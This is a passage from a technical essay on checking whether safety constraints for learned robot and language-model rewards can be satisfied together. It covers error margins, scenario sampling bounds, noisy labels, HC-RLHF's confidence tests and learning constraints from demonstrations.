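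No better bound is possible here, because if every coefficient is larger than estimated by exactly 1/R, the weights (R/6, R/3, R/2) satisfy all three requirements. The limit on the weights is also necessary, because without it, changing the 3 in the work requirement to 3.0001 removes the conflict. Solver rounding raises the same issue, but measurement errors are usually much larger.

### When a witness survives errors

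A witness needs enough room in each constraint separately. If aᵢ and Eᵢ are the i-th rows of A and E, then w still satisfies the true constraints if, for every i,

aᵢ·w − cᵢ ≥ ‖w‖ ‖Eᵢ‖* + |eᵢ|

With the work requirement relaxed to 4t > s, the weights (3, 7, 11) make all three left-hand sides equal 1. The weights add up to 21, so they still satisfy all three constraints as long as each coefficient is off by less than 1/21, or about 0.048.

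No other weights would tolerate larger errors. If every coefficient were lower by 1/21, the multipliers (23, 7, 12) would prove that the requirements conflict. The distance to infeasibility, measured by the largest change to any coefficient, is therefore exactly 1/21.

Renegar developed this idea in the 1990s. *An Oblivious Ellipsoid Algorithm for Solving a System of (In)Feasible Linear Inequalities* (2019) describes his "distance to ill-posedness" as essentially the size of the smallest change in the data that makes a feasible system infeasible, or the reverse. For the robot's original strict requirements, this distance is zero because an arbitrarily small change makes them compatible. *A coordinate-free condition number for convex programming* (2011) adds that, for a feasible system, a smallest change can always be chosen so that every row moves by a multiple of the same vector. Lowering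 every coefficient by 1/21 is such a change.

The distance also depends on how the designer writes the constraints. *Smoothed Analysis of Interior-Point Algorithms* notes that rewriting a linear program often changes its condition number, which Renegar defined from this distance. Writing the care constraint as 10b − 20t > 0 raises the distance from 0.048 to about 0.094 without changing the requirement. A designer should therefore work out the error in each coefficient from the measurements instead of assuming the same error for all of them.

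### How many trials a certificate needs

In the fetching task, the designer wanted success with probability at least 0.8 and harm with probability at most 0.1. Suppose the probabilities for each action were estimated from trials, with 0.9 for success and 0.3 for harm under the risky action, and 0.5 for success and 0.05 for harm under the careful action.

With multipliers of 1 for both limits, the risky action's score is success minus harm, or 0.6, and the certificate needs the true score to be below 0.7. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent results is far from its true value. If the true score is 0.7 or more, about 1,060 trials are enough to keep the chance of an average score of 0.6 or less to at most 0.5%.

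A harm multiplier of 1.5 reduces the number of trials needed. The risky action's score is then 0.9 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, while the limits require 0.8 − 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.65. The wider gap more than offsets the wider range of possible scores, so about 410 trials are enough for the risky action and about 330 for the careful one. The designer should choose the multipliers before running these trials, or on separate data, because picking the ones that make the conflict look clearest from the same data would bias the test.

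### A sample from a longer list

Often the designer can't list all the constraints, because each warehouse layout or customer request may add its own, and there may be infinitely many. A common shortcut is to draw N situations at random and impose only their constraints.

If the sampled constraints conflict, so does the full set, because adding constraints can't create a solution. But a solution for the sample may violate constraints outside it. Calafiore and Campi (2004), in *Uncertain convex programs*, bound how often this happens. Suppose there are d parameters, every constraint is convex, and the designer chooses the point that minimises a linear objective over the sampled constraints. On average over samples, the probability that this point violates a newly drawn constraint is at most

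d/(N + 1)

With ten parameters and 999 samples, that is 1%.

The bound comes from drawing N + 1 constraints and hiding one at random. The optimum for the other N can violate the hidden constraint only if that constraint affects the solution, and at most d of the N + 1 constraints can do so. The constraint sets and the set of points with a better objective value than the optimum are all convex and have no point in common, so by Helly's theorem some group of at most d + 1 of them conflicts. Since the constraints are compatible with one another, this group must include the set of better points, which leaves at most d constraints to determine the optimum. *A note on the expected probability of constraint violation* (Calafiore, 2009) makes the result exact by replacing d with the expected number of constraints that determine the optimum.

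An average can hide a few very bad samples. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, show in work from 2008 that the probability of drawing a sample whose solution violates more than a share ε of the constraints is at most

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

This is the probability of fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Equality holds for problems in which exactly d constraints determine the optimum, so no general bound can be lower. For ten parameters, if the designer accepts a one in 100,000 chance of a bad sample, the required sample sizes are:

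| Largest acceptable share of violations | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 581 |
| 1% | 2,942 |
| 0.1% | 29,513 |

Using only the bound on the average, the designer would need 100 million samples for the 1% row.

These results hold for any distribution, provided the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the situations the robot will meet. The solutions to the sampled constraints must also fill some volume, and the optimum must be unique, though the designer can break ties by taking the optimum closest to the origin. The bounds apply only to the optimum, so another point that satisfies the same sample may violate far more of the remaining constraints.

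### Why a sampled solution doesn't prove feasibility

An example adapted from Calafiore and Campi shows how a sample can miss a conflict. Suppose one situation in a million requires x ≥ 1,000,000, all others require x ≥ 0, and x can't exceed 1,000. No x satisfies all of these constraints. But a sample of 2,942 situations has a 99.7% chance of missing the rare one, and the designer then gets x = 0, which satisfies nearly every constraint. In safety work, the rare situation may matter most. The designer can sample dangerous situations more often, but the bound then applies to the altered distribution.

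Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013) say in *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* that they know of no clear general connection between a solution to the sampled constraints and feasibility in every situation, but their results give one under extra assumptions. Suppose that moving a distance r from one situation to another changes a constraint's value by at most Lr, and that the situations within r of any given one have a combined probability of at least g(r). A point that misses a constraint by more than Lr in one situation then violates it in every situation within r. So if the point's total probability of violation is below g(r), it misses no constraint by more than Lr in any situation. By tightening every sampled constraint by Lr before solving, the designer can get a solution that, with high confidence, satisfies every constraint in every situation.

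This works when a situation has few dimensions. If the situation is described by one number spread evenly between 0 and 1, a violation probability of 1% corresponds to r = 0.01. If it is described by ten such numbers, r rises to about 0.63, more than half the range of each number. Tightening the constraints by that much would often leave no solution.

If the sampled constraints conflict, the designer can allow violations but penalize them, as with the elastic constraints described earlier. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) presents software that solves such problems and then bounds the probability that the solution violates a new constraint. The bound depends on the solution's complexity, which is the number of violated constraints plus the number of satisfied ones needed to determine the solution. With 1,000 samples and a one in 100,000 chance that the bound is wrong, the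 bound is about 3.5% if the complexity is 10 and 9.3% if it is 50.

The parameters of a neural network usually enter the constraints in a non-convex way, which makes sampling harder to use. *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints* (2026) explains that a constraint the solution satisfies by a margin may still help determine that solution. Finding the complexity may then require removing the constraints one at a time and solving the problem again after each removal. The designer also can't calculate in advance how many samples will be enough.

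### False conflicts from wrong labels

Sampled constraints prove a conflict only if each one is correct, and human labels are often wrong. If each of 100 preference labels independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

One wrong label often makes a consistent list of preferences infeasible. This happens exactly when the other labels imply the correct answer. For example, if six of 100 preferences imply the other 94, reversing any one of those 94 creates a conflict.

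Asking several people the same question helps if their errors are independent. The chance that all 100 labels are right rises to about 48% with a majority vote of three, and to about 89% with five. More votes don't help if people misread a question in the same way.

A soft margin treats every preference as an elastic constraint. It tolerates scattered errors, but it always returns some weights, so it can't detect a conflict. It can also treat a correct safety label as noise when many other labels outweigh it. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) discusses sampled problems in which the designer removes outliers, which carries the same risk because the only label about stop requests might look like an outlier.

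With a model of how judges err, their disagreement can be used to estimate how far a system's behaviour is from a safety threshold. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a judge says whether the behaviour meets a harmlessness requirement. The probability of a yes rises with x, the amount by which the behaviour exceeds the threshold, and is commonly modelled as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With this curve, if a share p of judges say yes, the estimate of x is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is about 1.4 when p is 80%. Near-unanimous answers give poor estimates, because an error of half a percentage point in p changes the estimate by about 0.02 when p is 50% but by about 0.5 when p is 99%. If the assumed curve is wrong, more labels won't correct the estimate.

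Confidence bounds quantify the remaining uncertainty. At each training update, the method of Chen and colleagues makes 2m + 1 estimates for m constraints and allows each a failure probability of δ/(2m + 1), so all the estimates are accurate together with probability at least 1 − δ. The method uses these bounds to keep every policy it tries within the limits. In experiments that included a language-model task, its policies stayed within the limits throughout training. A method with changing multipliers came closer to the best reward but repeatedly broke the limits.

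The guarantee requires many human labels. The leading term in the number of labels grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the accuracy, so halving ε multiplies that term by 256. The method also needs a starting policy that satisfies every limit by a margin, so it doesn't determine whether such a policy exists.

A designer can also use confidence bounds to check whether the constraints can all be satisfied together. If some parameters satisfy every constraint at the most pessimistic values within the bounds, the answer is "yes". If a certificate of infeasibility holds even at the most optimistic values, the answer is "no". Otherwise the answer is "unknown", and more data may settle it. The first two answers are correct only with high probability.

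### Algorithms that may answer "no solution found"

Some learning algorithms can return the equivalent of "unknown". *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes Seldonian algorithms, for which the designer defines unsafe behaviour and sets a limit δ on the probability of returning an unsafe solution. The algorithm may return "No Solution Found" instead, because there might be too little data for any algorithm to stay within the limit if it had to return a solution. An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the definition but is useless, like a feasibility checker that always returns "unknown".

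Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the framework to language models. Their method, HC-RLHF, uses a learned cost that measures harmfulness and has three steps:

1. It divides the prompts into a training set and a safety-test set.
2. It trains a candidate model to maximise a learned reward while keeping a deliberately high estimate of the average cost below a threshold.
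3. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's average cost from the safety-test set. It returns the model if the bound is within the threshold, and otherwise answers "No Solution Found".

The high estimate in step 2 is the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It is set high because training compares many settings and may favour one that looks safe by luck.

The bound in step 3 is the average cost plus t × (standard deviation)/√m, where m is the number of test prompts and t comes from Student's t-distribution. Suppose the threshold is 0, and a candidate has an average cost of −0.1 with a standard deviation of 2. For δ = 0.1, t is about 1.29. With 100 test prompts, the bound is about 0.16, so the method returns "No Solution Found" because there is too little data, rather than because the constraints conflict. With 4,000 prompts and the same average and standard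 deviation, the bound is about −0.06 and the candidate passes.

An algorithm can return "No Solution Found" even when the constraints don't conflict, for example because the optimiser is poor or the training constraint is too pessimistic. More test data helps only if the candidate's true cost is below the threshold. To prove a conflict, the designer would need a bound that covers every possible model.

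Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with a version of Qwen2-1.5B, 1,000 training prompts and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none was unsafe on a large held-out set. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent runs would all succeed only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Because every candidate passed, the experiment also didn't show how often the method would reject a good model.

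A second experiment used a version of Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the safety test. Chittepu and colleagues compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, in one run at each of five cost thresholds: 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. HC-RLHF's results show that those two thresholds were feasible, but a designer who had tried only Safe RLHF could easily have concluded that they weren't.

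The guarantee assumes that the average cost in the test is approximately normally distributed and that prompts don't change after deployment. It applies to the learned cost, not to harm itself. The cost model learns only from comparisons between pairs of responses, so its costs would fit the comparisons equally well if 5 were added to each of them. A threshold of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning until the designer calibrates the scale, for example against responses that people have judged acceptable. The published algorithm also fails to subtract the threshold from the costs before the safety test. This makes no difference when the threshold is 0, but with a threshold of −12, the test as written would accept models whose average cost is above the threshold.

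### Conflicts caused by missing features

Correct labels can also conflict when the features omit something the designer cares about. Suppose a robot's reward counts completed tasks, with weight t, and minutes spent waiting, with weight m. The designer wants the robot to finish a task rather than wait a minute when the aisle is empty, so t > m, but to wait when someone is standing in it, so m > t. Adding the two inequalities with multipliers (1, 1) gives 0 > 0, so no weights satisfy both.

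Adding a feature that counts how often the robot passes close to a person, with weight n, changes the second requirement to m > t + n. The weights t = 1, m = 0 and n = −2 then satisfy both requirements. Like the earlier feature for provoked stop requests, this one separates two situations that the reward previously could not distinguish.

This works because a new feature adds a column u to the matrix A, and a certificate y for the old list remains valid only if yᵀu = 0. Here u = (0, −1), so combining the constraints with the old multipliers gives −n > 0, which the designer can satisfy by choosing a negative n. If any old certificate does satisfy yᵀu = 0, the conflict remains. A designer can therefore check whether a proposed feature could help before measuring anything else.

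Brown and colleagues defended linear rewards by arguing that features can be arbitrarily complicated. An infeasible result therefore usually shows only that no linear reward on the chosen features satisfies all the constraints. At the extreme, a feature that records which option the designer preferred would make every consistent set of labels feasible, but it would not help predict preferences in new cases. The designer should therefore test added features on preferences not used to choose them.

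Opposite labels for exactly the same pair of trajectories conflict whatever the features are, because the two constraints add up to 0 > 0. Repeating the question helps find the cause. If the answers vary at random, the labels are noisy, but if they depend consistently on circumstances, such as who is in the aisle, a feature is probably missing.

### Learning constraints from safe behaviour

A designer who can't write down the constraints may be able to collect examples of safe behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that the demonstrator's objective and the way the system moves are known. If so, any trajectory that the demonstrator could have taken, and that scores better on the objective than the demonstrated one, must be unsafe. The method samples such trajectories and learns a region that is guaranteed to be unsafe.

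*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows how to infer safety limits without knowing what each demonstrator wanted. The method assumes only that all the demonstrations respect the same limits and that the costs being limited are linear in known features. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its expected discounted feature counts. Because the limits are linear in these coordinates, the safe points form a convex set, so any policy whose point lies in the convex hull of the demonstrated points is safe.

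For example, suppose two safe policies have feature counts of (1, 4) and (3, 1). A policy with counts of (2, 2.5), halfway between them, must be safe too. The method can't guarantee that a policy with counts of (1, 1) is safe, because it doesn't assume that less of a feature is safer. Without further assumptions, no set larger than the convex hull of the demonstrations' feature counts is guaranteed to be safe, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of limits would allow every demonstration but forbid that policy.

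Lindner and colleagues convert the hull into linear constraints and optimise a policy for a new reward within them. In the environment where the demonstrations took place, these constraints are jointly feasible because every demonstration satisfies all of them. They may conflict when the environment changes or the designer adds another requirement. But such a conflict doesn't prove that the true constraints conflict, because the true safe set may be larger than the hull. The method of Chou and colleagues, by contrast, forbids only behaviour that is certainly unsafe, so any conflict involving its learned constraints is real, but a policy that it allows may still be unsafe.

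Lindner and colleagues prove that the usual alternative, inferring a reward from the demonstrations, can't guarantee safety. Sometimes only a policy that randomises its actions meets the limits, as in the fetching task with the lower success requirement. But an agent can always maximise a reward with a deterministic policy, which in these cases would break the limits. They also show that for two different rewards, there may be no single penalty that yields the best safe policy when added to each.

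In practice, the designer has to estimate the feature counts from runs of each policy. Lindner and colleagues' bound on the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). The bound is too small when γ is close to 1, because total costs can vary by up to 1/(1 − γ) and the number of runs Hoeffding's inequality requires grows with the square of that range. With γ = 0.9, three limits and 20 demonstrated policies, it requires about 35,000 runs of each policy to ensure, with 95% probability, that no policy in the hull exceeds a limit by more than 0.1.

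Lindner and colleagues tested the method on 10×10 grids and in a simulated road intersection, using synthetic demonstrations. Its policies stayed safe in both settings, including when it learned from traffic with defensive drivers and was then tested with aggressive ones. It needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high rewards at the intersection. Policies based on inferred rewards usually avoided crashes there but often broke speed limits or drove too close to other cars.

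In the intersection task, the optimiser sometimes failed to find any policy in a small hull. The method then used a default controller that stopped before the intersection, which was safe but earned no reward. Lindner and colleagues think the optimiser's random search probably caused these failures, so they count as "unknown" rather than "infeasible".

The method requires every demonstration to be safe, because one unsafe example can add many unsafe policies to the hull. It also needs suitable features. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls the convex hull unsuitable for the environments it studies and learns a decision tree instead. People can read the tree's rules directly, and according to the paper it should also overfit less, because it uses only the most informative features. But a tree can mark several separate regions as safe,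 and their union may not be convex. The designer would then have to check each region separately, and could report a conflict only after ruling out all of them.
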